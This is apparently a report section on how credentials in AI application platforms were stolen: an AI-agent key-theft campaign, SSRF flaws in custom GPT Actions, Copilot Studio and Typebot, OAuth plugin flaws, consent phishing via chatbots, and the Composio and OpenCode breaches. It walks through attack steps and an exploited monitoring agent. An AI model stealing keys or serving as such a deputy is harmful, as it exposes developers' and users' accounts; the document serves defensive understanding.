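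Thieves have started to look for these keys automatically. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes a campaign that began on 3 October 2026. Amazon says it disrupted the campaign on 5 November. The attackers used Artex, an open-source system of AI agents for testing security. Their agents searched the internet for exposed AI software, took the API keys they found, tested them and added the working ones to a shared pool. The agents then used the pooled keys to make the model requests they needed to find more keys.

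The agents' targets included Dify and FastGPT, which developers use to build custom AI applications, and LiteLLM, which forwards requests to many model providers. Amazon learned of the campaign because the agents also attacked its decoy systems, and their requests to the decoys contained records of their work. Those records listed hundreds of targets, although Amazon cautions that the agents had not necessarily broken into all of them.

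## Two flaws in how platforms send requests for developers

The agents in the Artex campaign found keys on servers that developers had left exposed. A developer can reduce that risk by storing the key with a platform, but the platform must retrieve the key each time it calls an outside service. In late 2025 and 2026, serious flaws came to light in how OpenAI's custom GPTs and Typebot, an open-source chatbot builder, made such calls.

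### Server-side request forgery

In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker makes a server send a request to a destination that its operator did not intend. Many web applications fetch addresses that users supply, which can expose them to this attack. MDN's *Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)* gives the example of a service that downloads an image from any address it receives. If the server can also reach the company's intranet, a user can submit an intranet address and get back data they could not have opened directly. A firewall may not stop this, as OWASP's *A10:2021* (2021) points out, because the request comes from a machine the firewall trusts.

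SSRF is another case of the confused deputy, with a server as the deputy instead of a model. The coding guide *Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF) Prevention* quotes a definition by the security firm PortSwigger that gives two ways to exploit it. An attacker can direct the server's request to an internal system and read the reply, or direct it to an outside server and collect any credential the request carries.

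Platforms for custom applications are especially exposed because developers need them to call addresses the developers choose. According to Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel*, OpenAI says that ChatGPT's Python environment cannot send requests directly to the internet. Actions, however, exist to contact outside services, so OpenAI could not simply block their requests.

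### The flaw in custom GPT Actions

SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Vulnerability Exposed Underlying Cloud Infrastructure* reports that Jacob Krut, a security engineer at Open Security, was building a custom GPT when he noticed that he could choose the address to which an Action sent requests. The GPT editor's "Test" button sent the request from OpenAI's servers. Krut disclosed the flaw in November 2025, after OpenAI had fixed it.

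Krut targeted the Instance Metadata Service of Azure, the Microsoft cloud on which these servers ran. A machine in Azure can request details about itself and an access token from this service. The token lets programs on the machine use other Azure resources without a stored password. OpenAI's server could contact the service, which outsiders cannot reach.

Underhill (2025), in *ChatGPT Exploited Through SSRF Flaw in Custom GPT Actions*, describes how three features of the platform combined to let Krut reach it:

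1. **A developer-supplied address.** The editor accepted any address that used HTTPS, the encrypted web protocol. The metadata service uses unencrypted HTTP, so Krut could not enter its address directly.
2. **Redirects.** A redirect is a reply that sends the caller on to another address, which websites use when a page has moved. Krut entered the address of an outside server that redirected callers to the metadata service. OpenAI's server followed the redirect, but the metadata service turned the request down because it lacked a particular header, a labelled line of information that accompanies a request.
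3. **A freely named authentication header.** Outside services expect an API key under different header names, so the editor let developers choose the name. Krut chose the name that Azure required and entered the expected value in place of a key. The metadata service then answered, and Krut obtained a valid token for Azure's management API.

Azure requires the header so that the metadata service rejects requests that reach it by accident or through an unwanted redirect. This works only if a person who controls the destination cannot also control the headers, and the GPT editor let developers control both. If OpenAI's server had dropped the supposed key when the redirect led to a different host, the metadata service would have rejected the request again.

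### What Krut showed and what might have followed

OpenAI rated the flaw high severity and patched it quickly, according to SecurityWeek. Krut had shown that an outsider could obtain a valid token for OpenAI's cloud environment. Neither SecurityWeek nor Underhill reports that he used the token or saw any developer's API key or any user's conversation.

The warnings about worse outcomes are therefore conjecture. SecurityWeek writes that Krut "could have gained access" to the underlying infrastructure. Underhill calls the tokens "privileged" and warns of lateral movement, in which an attacker uses one system to get into others. But a token for Azure's management API mainly proves which identity is calling. The permissions OpenAI had assigned to that identity might have allowed a great deal or almost nothing. Krut said the flaw was not the most severe he had found.

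Researchers at the security firm Tenable went further in 2024 with a similar flaw in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building custom chatbots. *SSRFing the Web with the Help of Copilot Studio* describes how they, too, used a redirect and custom headers to get a token from Azure's metadata service. They used the token to look for other resources and found an internal database and its master keys. A firewall restricted the database to Microsoft's machines, so they also sent their database request through the chatbot. The database accepted it, which indicated that they could read and change its contents.

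Even then, the researchers found that no other customers' data was immediately accessible, although customers shared the infrastructure. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and had fixed it by 31 July 2024, according to Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio SSRF* (2024).

Criminals have used the same method. The University of Wisconsin teaching text *Server Side Request Forgery* explains that the attacker who breached the bank Capital One used credentials obtained through SSRF to reach further resources. These cases justify treating a leaked cloud token as an emergency, but they cannot show what Krut's token would have given access to, because OpenAI set its permissions.

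### The Typebot flaw

Typebot teams build chatbots in a shared workspace that also stores their credentials, and they can admit guests with few rights. In versions before 3.17.0, a guest could steal the workspace's keys for OpenAI and for other model services that accept requests in the same format, according to *CVE-2026-48766 Detail* (2026) in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD).

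The fault lay in a helper function that asks a model provider which models it offers. Whoever called the function could specify the provider's address, presumably because many providers use OpenAI's format. An attack would have gone like this:

1. The guest lists the workspace's credentials. Typebot returns an identifier for each one but not the secret itself.
2. The guest calls the helper function with one of the identifiers and the address of a server that the guest controls.
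3. Typebot checks whether the guest may read the workspace, which every guest may.
4. Typebot decrypts the key, adds it to the request and sends it to the guest's server.

Encrypting the stored key made no difference, because Typebot decrypted it for the guest.

Suppose the travel assistant's developer had rebuilt it in Typebot and invited a freelance copy editor as a guest to check the wording. The copy editor could have taken the model key and kept using it after the job ended. Neither removing the copy editor from the workspace nor updating Typebot would have cancelled the key. A developer who had guests in an older version and does not fully trust them should therefore also replace the keys.

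OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-48766* (2026) gives the flaw a severity of 7.6 out of 10 and lists no known exploitation. The lack of known exploitation is only mildly reassuring, because Typebot sends the same kind of request in normal use, so a workspace's owner could easily miss a theft.

Developers should update past version 3.17.0 to 3.18.0. The newer version fixed a separate flaw in email sign-in that let an attacker who knew a user's email address break into the account and reach its connected credentials, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-62862*.

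### Two directions of leakage

| | Custom GPT Actions | Typebot |
|---|---|---|
| Who could attack | Someone building a GPT | A guest in the developer's workspace |
| What the attacker controlled | The address and a header's name and value | The address and the choice of stored key |
| Where the request ended up | An internal cloud service | The attacker's own server |
| Whose credential leaked | OpenAI's | The developer's |
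| Where the credential appeared | In the reply | In the request |

In the custom GPT flaw, the attacker acted as the developer and the platform was the victim. Other developers were at risk only if the token gave access to something of theirs. The Typebot flaw exposed a developer's key directly.

NVD classifies the Typebot flaw as exposure of sensitive information, not SSRF. But it fits the standard definition of SSRF that VulDB's *baptisteArno typebot.io up to 3.17.1 HTTP Interface server-side request forgery* quotes, in which a server fetches an address without making sure that the request goes to the expected destination. A team that thinks of SSRF only as a way into internal systems might block only internal addresses. That would have stopped Krut but not the Typebot guest, whose server could have had an ordinary public address.

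Defensive instructions to a model would not have stopped either attack, because neither required deceiving one. Krut could send his request with the editor's "Test" button, and the Typebot guest would have called a function directly.

### Fixed destinations for each credential

The simplest fix for the Typebot flaw is to store each key with the host it may be sent to. The server then takes the address from that record and ignores any address in the caller's request. The platform can require anyone who changes the host to enter the key again, so that only someone who already has the key can send it somewhere new.

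OWASP recommends an allow list, which permits only named destinations, and Underhill also advises limiting servers to approved external services. A platform operator can keep a separate list for each credential, so the travel assistant's fare-search key would go only to the fare service. It cannot use one list for everybody, because developers connect to thousands of different services.

This would not have stopped Krut, because he supplied both the address and the "key". To protect itself from a malicious developer, the platform also has to prevent requests from reaching its own internal systems.

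### Checks on every request and redirect

Typebot's own history shows how hard those checks are to get right. On 13 November 2025, the day of Underhill's article, Tenable's *CVE-2025-64709* (2025) listed a critical flaw much like the one in custom GPTs. Typebot users could send requests with custom headers to the metadata service of Amazon's cloud and obtain temporary credentials. Version 3.13.1 fixed it, and Typebot added checks to block internal addresses. Over the next eight months, four further flaws showed ways around them:

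- Typebot checked the address that a user supplied but not the address to which a redirect then led, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-39965 Detail* (2026). Version 3.16.0 fixed this.
- A second function could send requests without going through the check at all. An attacker did not even need an account, and GCVE (2026), another vulnerability database, gives the flaw the maximum severity of 10. Version 3.16.0 fixed this too.
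- Typebot looked up a host's numerical address once for the check and again for the request. VulDB describes how an attacker could give a harmless address the first time and an internal one the second. The fix came in version 3.17.2.
- The list of blocked addresses left out one special way of writing a local address, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-49213* (2026). Version 3.17.2 closed this gap as well.

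OWASP warns against relying on lists of forbidden addresses because attackers know many ways around them. It is safer for the server to look up the numerical address, confirm that it is public, and connect to that same address without a second lookup. The server must repeat this after every redirect or, as OWASP advises, refuse redirects. Refusing them would break some legitimate connections, but a developer can usually enter the final address instead.

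Another part of the program can bypass any check in it, as Typebot's second function did, so OWASP also recommends network controls. The platform can put the servers that make outside calls on a separate network, with a firewall that blocks the metadata service and other internal systems. Giving those servers' cloud identity few permissions also limits what an attacker can do with a stolen token.

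OWASP advises against passing raw replies back to users. Following this advice would have hidden the token from Krut, but it suits these platforms poorly. An Action is useful only because it returns data from the outside service, and a developer testing one needs to see what came back.

### Reserved header names

A platform can let developers choose the name of the authentication header but refuse names that have a special meaning inside its cloud. Refusing them would have stopped Krut at the last step. The platform must also check the header's value. In Copilot Studio, Tenable's researchers put line breaks into a value to disable another header that would have made Azure reject the request.

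A list of reserved names can have gaps, just like a list of blocked addresses, so the server should also remove any developer-supplied authentication header before it follows a redirect to another host. This also protects honest developers, because the server could otherwise send their real keys to whatever host the outside service redirects to.

### Permission to use a credential

Typebot 3.17.0 also fixed a related flaw. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-48767* (2026), a guest could request the workspace's Google Sheets connection and receive a working OAuth token. Fixed destinations would not have prevented this, because Typebot returned the token directly rather than sending it to an address the guest supplied. As with the model keys, Typebot had checked only whether the guest could read the workspace.

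Permission to view a workspace should not include permission to use its credentials. The copy editor needs to read the travel assistant's wording, and perhaps to see that it has a fare search, but has no reason to run searches at the developer's expense. Someone who needs to run them can do so through the server without receiving the key.

The platform has to check a user's access to a credential every time it uses that credential. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-39968* (2026) describes an earlier fix that made Typebot's editor check whether a user belonged to the credential's workspace, but the separate program that ran the chatbots still let any signed-in user use credentials from any workspace. The safest place for the check is the code that decrypts credentials, provided every part of the platform has to use that code.

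## Flaws in linking an application to a user's account

Typebot's flaws exposed credentials that developers had already stored. With OAuth, the platform first has to obtain a token for each user, and an attacker who interferes with this step can get into a user's account without access to the platform's credential store.

### From the sign-in button to a stored token

Suppose the travel assistant's developer has replaced the booking lookup's shared key with OAuth. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), a draft of the standard's next version, describes the usual method, the authorisation-code flow. ChatGPT is the client, the program that requests access, and the booking service issues the token.

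1. The traveller asks about a booking and clicks ChatGPT's sign-in button. The browser goes to the booking service with the application's client ID, the permissions it wants, a return address at ChatGPT, and a random "state" value that ChatGPT has tied to this browser session.
2. The booking service compares the return address with the one the developer registered. If they match, it asks the traveller to sign in and shows a consent screen with the application's name and the permissions. The sign-in proves who is asking for the code that follows.
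3. The service sends the browser back to the return address with a one-time code and the same state value. ChatGPT accepts the code only if the state value is the one it gave this browser, which shows that the same user began the sign-in.
4. ChatGPT's server sends the code directly to the booking service, along with the client ID and a secret that belongs to the application. The service checks the secret, checks that it issued the code to this client and that nobody has used it yet, and returns a token.
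5. ChatGPT stores the token and attaches it to this traveller's later calls. On each call, the booking service checks that the token is valid and covers the requested operation.

Web addresses can end up in browser histories, so the browser carries only the code, and the token passes directly between the servers. Hardt and colleagues recommend that a code expire within ten minutes.

A thief who copies the code in time still lacks the application's secret. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, by Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, describes a way around this called code injection. The thief starts their own sign-in and swaps in the stolen code at step 3. ChatGPT then redeems the code with the correct secret and connects the thief's ChatGPT account to the victim's bookings.

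A further check, PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), guards against this. At step 1 the client invents a long random string, the verifier, and sends only its hash, a fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly work out the original:

challenge = SHA-256(verifier)

At step 4 the client sends the verifier itself, and the service hashes it and compares the result with the challenge. An injected code fails because it was issued for a different challenge. Hardt and colleagues' draft requires PKCE, with one narrow exception.

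### Three missing checks in ChatGPT plugins

In 2023 Salt Labs examined the first ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI had introduced that March. These plugins preceded Actions and are different from the plugins now replacing custom GPTs. Salt Labs is part of Salt Security (2024), which sells API protection and published the findings on 13 March 2024. The findings covered three kinds of flaw, each involving a different missing check.

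One flaw was in ChatGPT's installation process for plugins. An attacker could create a plugin, begin to install it, and stop at step 3 with a return link that contained the attacker's own code. SC Media reported that if a victim who was logged in to ChatGPT clicked the link, ChatGPT installed the plugin on the victim's account without asking for confirmation. The plugin could then tell ChatGPT to send the attacker almost anything the victim typed, according to Salt's report, quoted by Paganini (2024) in *Researchers found multiple flaws in ChatGPT plugins*.

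In TechTarget's *Researchers warn devs of vulnerabilities in ChatGPT plugins*, Yaniv Balmas, Salt's head of research, explained that ChatGPT used a state value that an attacker could guess. If the value had been random and tied to the browser, ChatGPT would have rejected the link, because the victim had never begun the installation. OpenAI had to supply this check because ChatGPT was the client, and Balmas said the company had fixed the flaw.

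The fix also required plugin developers to cooperate, because a state value is useful only if the outside service sends it back. In July 2023, the month Salt reported the flaw, some developers found that ChatGPT had started refusing sign-ins when their servers left the value out. OpenAI's documentation had not mentioned it.

The second flaw was in PluginLab, a framework that handled sign-ins for the plugins developers built with it. One such plugin, AskTheCode, answered questions about the code users kept on the hosting service GitHub. Its request for a one-time code included a "memberID" for the user, and PluginLab issued the one-time code without checking that the request came from that person. Without the victim clicking on anything, an attacker could enter the victim's memberID, pass the resulting one-time code to ChatGPT, and have AskTheCode list and read the victim's private repositories.

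An attacker needed only a user's email address to find that user's memberID. The memberID was a hash of the address, and anyone can compute a hash from a known input. (The hash in PKCE is safe to send because the verifier is random and secret.) One of PluginLab's interfaces also returned the memberID for any email address submitted to it.

PluginLab trusted whatever memberID it received, when it should have verified at step 2 who was requesting the code. Making the memberID harder to predict would have been a poor fix because the requester would still have gone unverified. PKCE could not have provided this verification either, since the attacker started the flow and would have had the correct verifier. PluginLab was responsible for the check because developers relied on its framework to handle sign-ins, and it fixed the flaw.

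SecurityWeek reported that an attacker could have taken control of the victim's GitHub account. Salt Security described a narrower compromise, in which the attacker took over the victim's account with the plugin and so could do in GitHub what the plugin could do. That access was still serious for anyone with passwords or unreleased code in a private repository.

In the third case, several plugins did not check the return address. Salt demonstrated this on Charts by Kesem AI. The attacker sent the victim a sign-in link with the attacker's own server as the return address. When the victim clicked it, the plugin's service sent the victim's code to the attacker, who could inject it into ChatGPT and use the victim's account through the plugin. The developer had to supply this check because its service issued the codes. Kesem AI has since added the check.

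PKCE would not reliably have stopped this attack either. The attacker writes the link, so they can include the challenge from their own session. Lodderstedt and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, though they call such attacks complex. They therefore require services to match the return address exactly instead of using patterns. A careless pattern meant to admit every subdomain of one site may also admit an attacker's address that contains the site's name.

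OpenAI's documentation for Actions is less strict. Each GPT has its own return address, and a developer with several GPTs may register each address or a wildcard "depending on risk tolerance". A wildcard in place of the GPT's identifier would also match the address of an attacker's GPT. That GPT might then start a sign-in under the travel assistant's client ID, which OpenAI makes visible to users, and receive the code. Registering each address takes a little more work but prevents this attack.

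### What changed after the plugins

Salt found no evidence that anyone had exploited the three flaws. Balmas called exploitation "very theoretical" at the time, though he expected attackers to manage it eventually. Daniel Kennedy, an analyst at 451 Research, told TechTarget that manipulated return addresses were a familiar problem that tends to recur with each new technology.

According to Salt's report, custom GPTs solved most of these problems. But Balmas said his team had also found flaws with a similar impact in custom GPTs, and would not give details until OpenAI had time to fix them. OpenAI now requires a state value for Actions and stores the application's secret in encrypted form.

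The developer still has to set up the service's side correctly. Salt urged OpenAI to explain the risks of a faulty setup more clearly, and a thread on OpenAI's forum, *How to validate OpenAI calling /token for actions*, suggests why. A developer building a sign-in service asked what would stop anyone from requesting a token at step 4. Another participant explained that the developer's own server must check the client ID and secret.

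A developer who rebuilds the booking lookup as an MCP server has more to set up. OpenAI's *Authentication* tells developers to publish details of their sign-in service and to carry a "resource" value through the whole flow. This value identifies the server the user wants a token for. If each server rejects tokens meant for another, the operator of a fake booking server cannot use tokens issued for that server at the real one.

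### A genuine sign-in for an attacker's chatbot

Even with all these checks in place, an attacker can persuade the user to approve a malicious application. Datadog Security Labs' *CoPhish* (2025) demonstrates this with Copilot Studio, the Microsoft chatbot builder in which Tenable had found the server flaw. The demonstration chatbot had a page on a genuine Microsoft domain and resembled Microsoft's own Copilot assistant. One of the few visible differences was a small icon for Power Platform, the product family that includes Copilot Studio.

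The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker registers an application with Entra ID, Microsoft's sign-in service for organisations, and connects it to the chatbot's "Login" button.
2. The victim opens the chatbot's page, clicks the button, signs in to Microsoft and approves the permissions.
3. A Microsoft service shows the victim a number to type into the chat, which is normal for Copilot Studio. The chatbot then receives the victim's token.
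4. An extra action that the attacker has added to the chatbot's sign-in routine sends the token to the attacker's server.

Afterwards the chatbot works as usual. Someone monitoring the victim's network would see no connection to the attacker, because Copilot Studio sends the token from Microsoft's servers. The attacker can also have the chatbot use the token directly, for example to read the victim's email.

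The checks missing from the plugins would not have prevented this, because the victim began the sign-in, the return address was registered, and the client had the right secret. In such cases, Hardt and colleagues rely largely on the user to read the consent screen and refuse. A page on a Microsoft domain makes the user less likely to refuse.

The consent rules that Microsoft and its customers set are therefore the main technical defence. In July 2025 Microsoft changed its default rules so that ordinary users could no longer let an application read or change all their files and sites without an administrator's approval. Users could still give an application access to their email, chats, calendars and OneNote notebooks if it came from inside their own organisation. To exploit this, an attacker would first need to control an account there, but by default any member's account can register an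 application.

Certain administrators were easier for an outsider to target because the default rules do not apply to them. They could approve any application, including one registered elsewhere, for any permission that lets it act on a user's behalf.

### Microsoft's response and the remaining gaps

According to Digitpatrox's *New CoPhish attack steals OAuth tokens via Copilot Studio agents*, Microsoft said it was "taking action to address it through future product updates" and noted that the technique relies on social engineering. That is true, but Microsoft also controls what strangers can publish on its domain and what the consent rules allow.

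Microsoft had announced a further change to the default rules for late October 2025, which would stop ordinary users from approving access to email, chats and calendars. Of the gaps that Datadog had listed, only access to OneNote would remain, but administrators would still be exposed. Datadog therefore advises organisations to write their own stricter consent rules, to stop ordinary users from registering applications, and to watch their logs for new approvals and for changes to a chatbot's sign-in routine. Datadog sells log monitoring, but the first two measures don't require its products.

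TechRadar's *Experts warn Microsoft Copilot Studio agents are being hijacked* also lists multi-factor authentication, such as a code from a phone, as a defence. It could stop an attacker from taking over the account needed to register an internal application, but it would do little to protect a victim at the consent screen, who is signing in through Microsoft's real login page and would enter the phone code too.

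### From an imitation application to a connected account

Datadog's chatbot imitated a Microsoft product, but a copyist could use the same approach with a clone of a custom AI application. For example, someone could publish a copy of the travel assistant with the same name, icon and starter questions, and add a button for connecting the user's email "to find your booking confirmations". Travellers who know the original might think the button is a natural new feature. If they approve the connection, the copyist can read their email, which is far more valuable than the original's instructions.

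The copyist can set this up without those instructions. A convincing name and page may be enough to get a user to the consent screen, though the user has less reason to hesitate if the clone answers well. On a custom GPT, the copyist would also need to receive the token, since ChatGPT stores it. The copyist could, for example, have the GPT send its calls to the copyist's own server as if it were the email service.

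Neither the reports on CoPhish nor the studies of copied applications describe a cloned AI application being used to collect tokens. Datadog described a demonstration and named no victims, although SC Media's headline, *Microsoft Copilot Studio agents exploited in new phishing campaign*, suggests real attacks. The studies of clones mainly compared names and texts, so they could easily have missed a malicious sign-in button. Attackers have used the broader technique of having a malicious application ask for consent. Datadog cites an early Amnesty International report of applications that took full control of people's email, and a more recent report by the security firm Red Canary.

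A clone cannot take over the connections that users have already made to the original application. Each token belongs to the application that requested it, so the clone's creator has to persuade each user to approve a new one, and most clones have few users. By contrast, a thief who breaks into a service that stores many users' tokens can take them all at once.

The service behind the consent screen can also make this harder. Hardt and colleagues note that registration alone may prove nothing about who runs an application, and that a service can reserve sensitive permissions for developers whose identity it has verified. An email provider with such a rule could refuse the copyist's request before any traveller saw it.

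## The Composio and OpenCode breaches

Many developers leave their users' tokens with a connection broker, a company that stores credentials for many developers and makes API calls for their applications. On 21 May 2026, one such broker, Composio (2026), disclosed that an attacker had broken into its internal systems. In October, an attacker gained access to model-provider keys held by OpenCode, which makes an AI coding assistant, and some of its users reported fraudulent charges of over $1,000.

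### Why developers hand over credentials

Suppose the travel assistant's developer wants it to find booking confirmations in Gmail, put flights into Google Calendar and send itineraries to Slack. Without a broker, the developer has to register the application with Google and Slack, write the tool schemas, run each sign-in, store every user's tokens and renew them when they expire. A broker has already done most of this, so the developer opens one account, installs one API key and picks connectors from a list. *The Composio Breach* (Kapoor, 2026) attributes Composio's growth to demand for a quick way to give AI agents this kind of access.

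When a traveller asks about a booking, the developer's server sends the request to the broker with the developer's API key. The broker checks the key, looks up that traveller's Gmail token and uses it to call Google. Two kinds of credential are therefore at risk. The stored tokens and keys give access to accounts at outside services. The broker's own API keys each give access to one developer's project and, through it, to the accounts that users have connected.

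Central storage can also be good security practice. OpenCode's hosted service, Console, stores a team's keys for model providers and adds them to members' requests (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026), so members never see the keys and cannot take them when they leave the team. A broker can also afford security staff, unlike the developer of a travel assistant.

The drawback is that one break-in can affect everybody. Suppose 1,000 developers who store their own credentials each have a 2% chance of a breach in a given year, while a broker serving all of them has a 0.5% chance. About 20 of the independent developers would suffer a breach each year, compared with an average of five through the broker. But the broker would be breached about once every 200 years, and that one breach may reach all 1,000 developers. These figures are invented, and 0.5% may be too low, because an attacker will work much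 harder to get 1,000 developers' credentials than one developer's.

### Entry through a monitoring agent

Composio's bulletin gives the main attack in this order:

1. The attacker tried many combinations of exploits, using attack patterns generated by a language model, until they got a foothold in an internal AI agent. This agent monitored Composio's infrastructure and reported failing connectors.
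2. Through the agent, the attacker gained elevated access to the automated systems that repair connectors.
3. The attacker registered malicious tool definitions in the sandbox, the isolated environment where Composio runs tools.
4. After gaining further privileges step by step, the attacker could run any code they liked in the sandbox.

The monitoring agent was another confused deputy. A system that repairs connectors without waiting for an engineer needs permission to change them, so whoever controls it can change them too. In *The Composio breach*, a post for the security firm P0 Security, Brazill stresses that Composio's internal automation had this standing authority. On that view, the danger would have been much the same if the first system compromised had contained no language model.

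Composio does not explain how the attacker got from running code to obtaining users' tokens. Tools cannot work without credentials, so the sandbox presumably had some way of getting them.

Composio calls the attacker highly skilled and "likely augmented by advanced AI systems", citing the attacker's speed and knowledge of Composio's internal architecture. It published the attacker's network addresses but no logs that would let outsiders assess this description. A recently breached company also has a reason to describe its attacker as formidable.

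### Where the Gmail tokens fit

A separate notice in the same bulletin describes another route, in which the attacker compromised the Gmail OAuth tokens of some Composio employees and used them to get into "auxiliary systems" that accepted magic links. A magic link is a one-time sign-in link that a service emails to a user instead of asking for a password, so anyone who can read the inbox can request a link and use it to sign in.

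Kapoor puts this step first. In his account, the attacker used the token to open an employee's inbox and a magic link to get into the monitoring agent, and the code in the sandbox then led to a store of credentials. He says this order is based on Composio's public disclosure.

The bulletin does not support that much detail. Its main account does not mention email and says the attacker reached the monitoring agent by trying exploits. The notice about Gmail gives no time and does not list the agent among the auxiliary systems. It also says the attacker used this route from Composio's staging system, a copy used for testing, which would fit an attacker who was already inside.

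Kapoor may still be right, since a magic link would have been an easy way into an internal tool. But Composio's own account supports only the sequence from the agent to the sandbox, and it is unknown where the Gmail tokens fit in. Kapoor's employer, Material Security, sells a product that monitors OAuth connections, so an attack that starts with an OAuth token suits its marketing.

### 5,042 connections and 5,241 keys

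Composio's list of leaked connections by service adds up to 5,042, including 5,001 for GitHub and 12 for Gmail, the next highest. Nearly half of the 41 connections outside GitHub were Composio's own test accounts. Composio said the leaked connections were about 0.3% of its active connections, which implies that it had roughly 1.7 million.

The small percentage suggests that the attacker did not get the whole store, but the loss can still be serious for the people behind those 5,001 GitHub connections. One of the stolen GitHub tokens was Composio's own and gave access to its production code. Composio responded by obscuring parts of that code, starting with its sign-in systems, and took its dashboard offline during the work.

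The other widely reported figure, 5,241 API keys, is less certain. These keys were in a cache (a temporary store) that the attacker "likely had access to", and Composio revoked them as a precaution. Kapoor writes that the attacker stole them, and his article's subtitle counts them together with the GitHub tokens as "10,242 doors".

Adding up the GitHub tokens and Composio API keys is misleading even if the attacker took every key, because a GitHub token opens one account, whereas a Composio API key opens a developer's whole project. Before the breach, anyone with a developer's key could get connected users' actual access tokens from Composio's API if the "mask secrets" setting was off. One key might therefore have exposed thousands of users, or nobody if it belonged to an abandoned test project. Composio now hides the tokens regardless of the setting. It has not reported whether the attacker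 used any keys to get them.

### Revocation over one weekend

Composio advised customers to check their GitHub activity between 1:05 and 9:15 a.m. Pacific time on 21 May. Its bulletin was online by 11:45 that morning. Composio revoked all users' GitHub tokens, including those it had no reason to think the attacker had taken. At first, it contacted only the customers it knew to be affected.

At 5:00 a.m. on Saturday 23 May, Composio warned that some of its API keys might have leaked and gave every developer until 11:00 p.m. to install a new one. Less than two hours later, it announced that it was revoking the suspect keys. At 1:19 p.m. it said developers should also ask all their users to revoke their connected accounts. At 11:00 p.m. it began deleting every API key created before 11:00 p.m. on Friday, and applications whose developers had missed the warning stopped working.

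The eighteen-hour weekend deadline was defensible, though it was very short notice for a change to a live product. Composio did not know which keys had leaked, and each working key could open other people's accounts. Waiting until Monday would have given the attacker two more days.

Composio also restricted existing keys to the network addresses that each organisation had used in the two weeks before the breach. A thief using any other address could then do little with a stolen key, but the restriction also broke some legitimate applications whose addresses had changed.

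The stored OAuth tokens were easier to revoke than the stored API keys. OAuth services usually offer a standard way to revoke a token, and Composio used it for about 100 connectors. Revocation failed for under 5% of connections, including some Google ones that a company administrator had approved. Only seven connectors let Composio revoke API keys that users had pasted in. Composio asked more than 50 other providers, including OpenAI and Shopify, to flag and revoke exposed credentials themselves.

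Deleting a connection was not enough, because it removes the broker's copy of the token but the outside service may still accept any other copy, including a stolen one.

### What dependent developers had to do

Hyperagent, an AI agent service, used Composio to connect to its users' data. According to Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* (2026), Composio told it late on 21 May that the breach affected the GitHub tokens of a small number of Hyperagent's users. Hyperagent notified them the next day.

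On 23 May Hyperagent found more unusual activity connected with its Composio account. Hyperagent does not describe the activity, which might have come from a stolen API key. By then Composio was warning that other tokens might also have leaked, from as early as 11:00 p.m. Pacific time on 20 May, two hours before the period it had given for GitHub. Hyperagent switched off every integration that ran through Composio and checked independently that the OAuth tokens Composio said it had revoked no longer worked.

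Hyperagent then asked its users to sign in to each service they had connected, confirm that Composio no longer had access and review the activity since 21 May. Users who had entered an API key, for Telegram or Vercel for example, had to revoke it at that service and create a new one, because neither Hyperagent nor Composio could revoke it. The "disconnect" button on Hyperagent's page did not revoke anything.

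Mintlify, which hosts software documentation, used Composio for third-party connections in its Slack agent and its workflow product. The status page of Mintlify (2026) does not date its entries, so it is unclear when the company learned of the breach. Mintlify disabled the affected features, revoked its own credentials at Composio and tried to revoke its customers' credentials. It emailed every customer who might be affected. It later ended its existing Composio integrations and was looking for a secure way to restore the features.

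Mintlify had built its GitHub and GitLab connections itself, so Composio never held those tokens, and Mintlify avoided the kind of loss that made up 99% of Composio's list. This was partly luck, since nobody could have known which service the attacker would favour. But exposing a code repository is among the most damaging kinds of breach, and a developer can reasonably keep one or two sensitive connections in-house and leave the rest to a broker.

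A third customer, Hatz AI, had more reason to complain about the early information. According to its *Composio Tool Deprecation*, Composio first indicated that Hatz was unaffected, then late on 23 May recommended that everyone replace their keys and reset all connected accounts. Hatz disabled the integrations and revoked what it could. A broker's first all-clear reflects what its investigators have found so far, and developers who rely on the broker can act before it advises them to.

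The travel assistant could lose users even if no thief had touched their accounts. Suppose 2,000 travellers had connected Gmail through Composio. The developer would have to install a new broker key on Saturday, replace the fare-search key at the fare service if the broker held that too, and ask all the travellers to sign in again. If one in ten never did, 200 would lose the Gmail feature, and some might stop using the assistant.

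In its last listed update, on 27 May, Composio said the investigation was still under way. The company had not stated what data the attacker read with the stolen tokens.

### OpenCode Console

OpenCode was breached on the night of 16 to 17 October 2026. In an email to affected users, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, the company reported unauthorised access to "a legacy system that we were in the process of decommissioning". The system held keys for model providers that users had saved in their Console workspaces. OpenCode said the breach affected 1.4% of Console users. Co-founder Dax Raad said it did not involve the open-source program that people install on their own computers, because keys entered there never reach the company.

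Some users learned of the breach from their spending alerts before OpenCode announced it. Infobae's *Hackers vulneraron OpenCode* (2026) names one who reported charges of $281 from OpenAI and $168 from Anthropic, and another who put his losses at $1,700. A third reported more than $700 of OpenAI usage before disconnecting the key. These figures come from the users themselves, and people with large bills are more likely to post about them, so they can't be used to estimate the average loss.

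The providers could act without waiting for the keys' owners. Anthropic revoked the keys it considered compromised, and Google suspended projects that showed signs of misuse. OpenAI returned the credits the attackers had used, and OpenCode was also reimbursing users, according to UA.News' *Incident at OpenCode Console affected 1.4% of users*.

According to Infobae, Raad said that the attackers kept trying to break into OpenCode for 48 hours, and that safety filters stopped the AI models his team used from analysing the malicious code. The team made more progress after OpenAI admitted it to Daybreak Blue, a programme that gives verified defenders less restrictive models.

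OpenCode assured users who had received no email that they were unaffected. Safeguard, a software security firm, advised them to review their keys anyway, which is sensible after what happened to Hatz. Safeguard also recommends creating a replacement key before revoking the old one, to avoid an outage. But if someone else is already spending money with the old key, the owner should revoke it at once and accept the outage.

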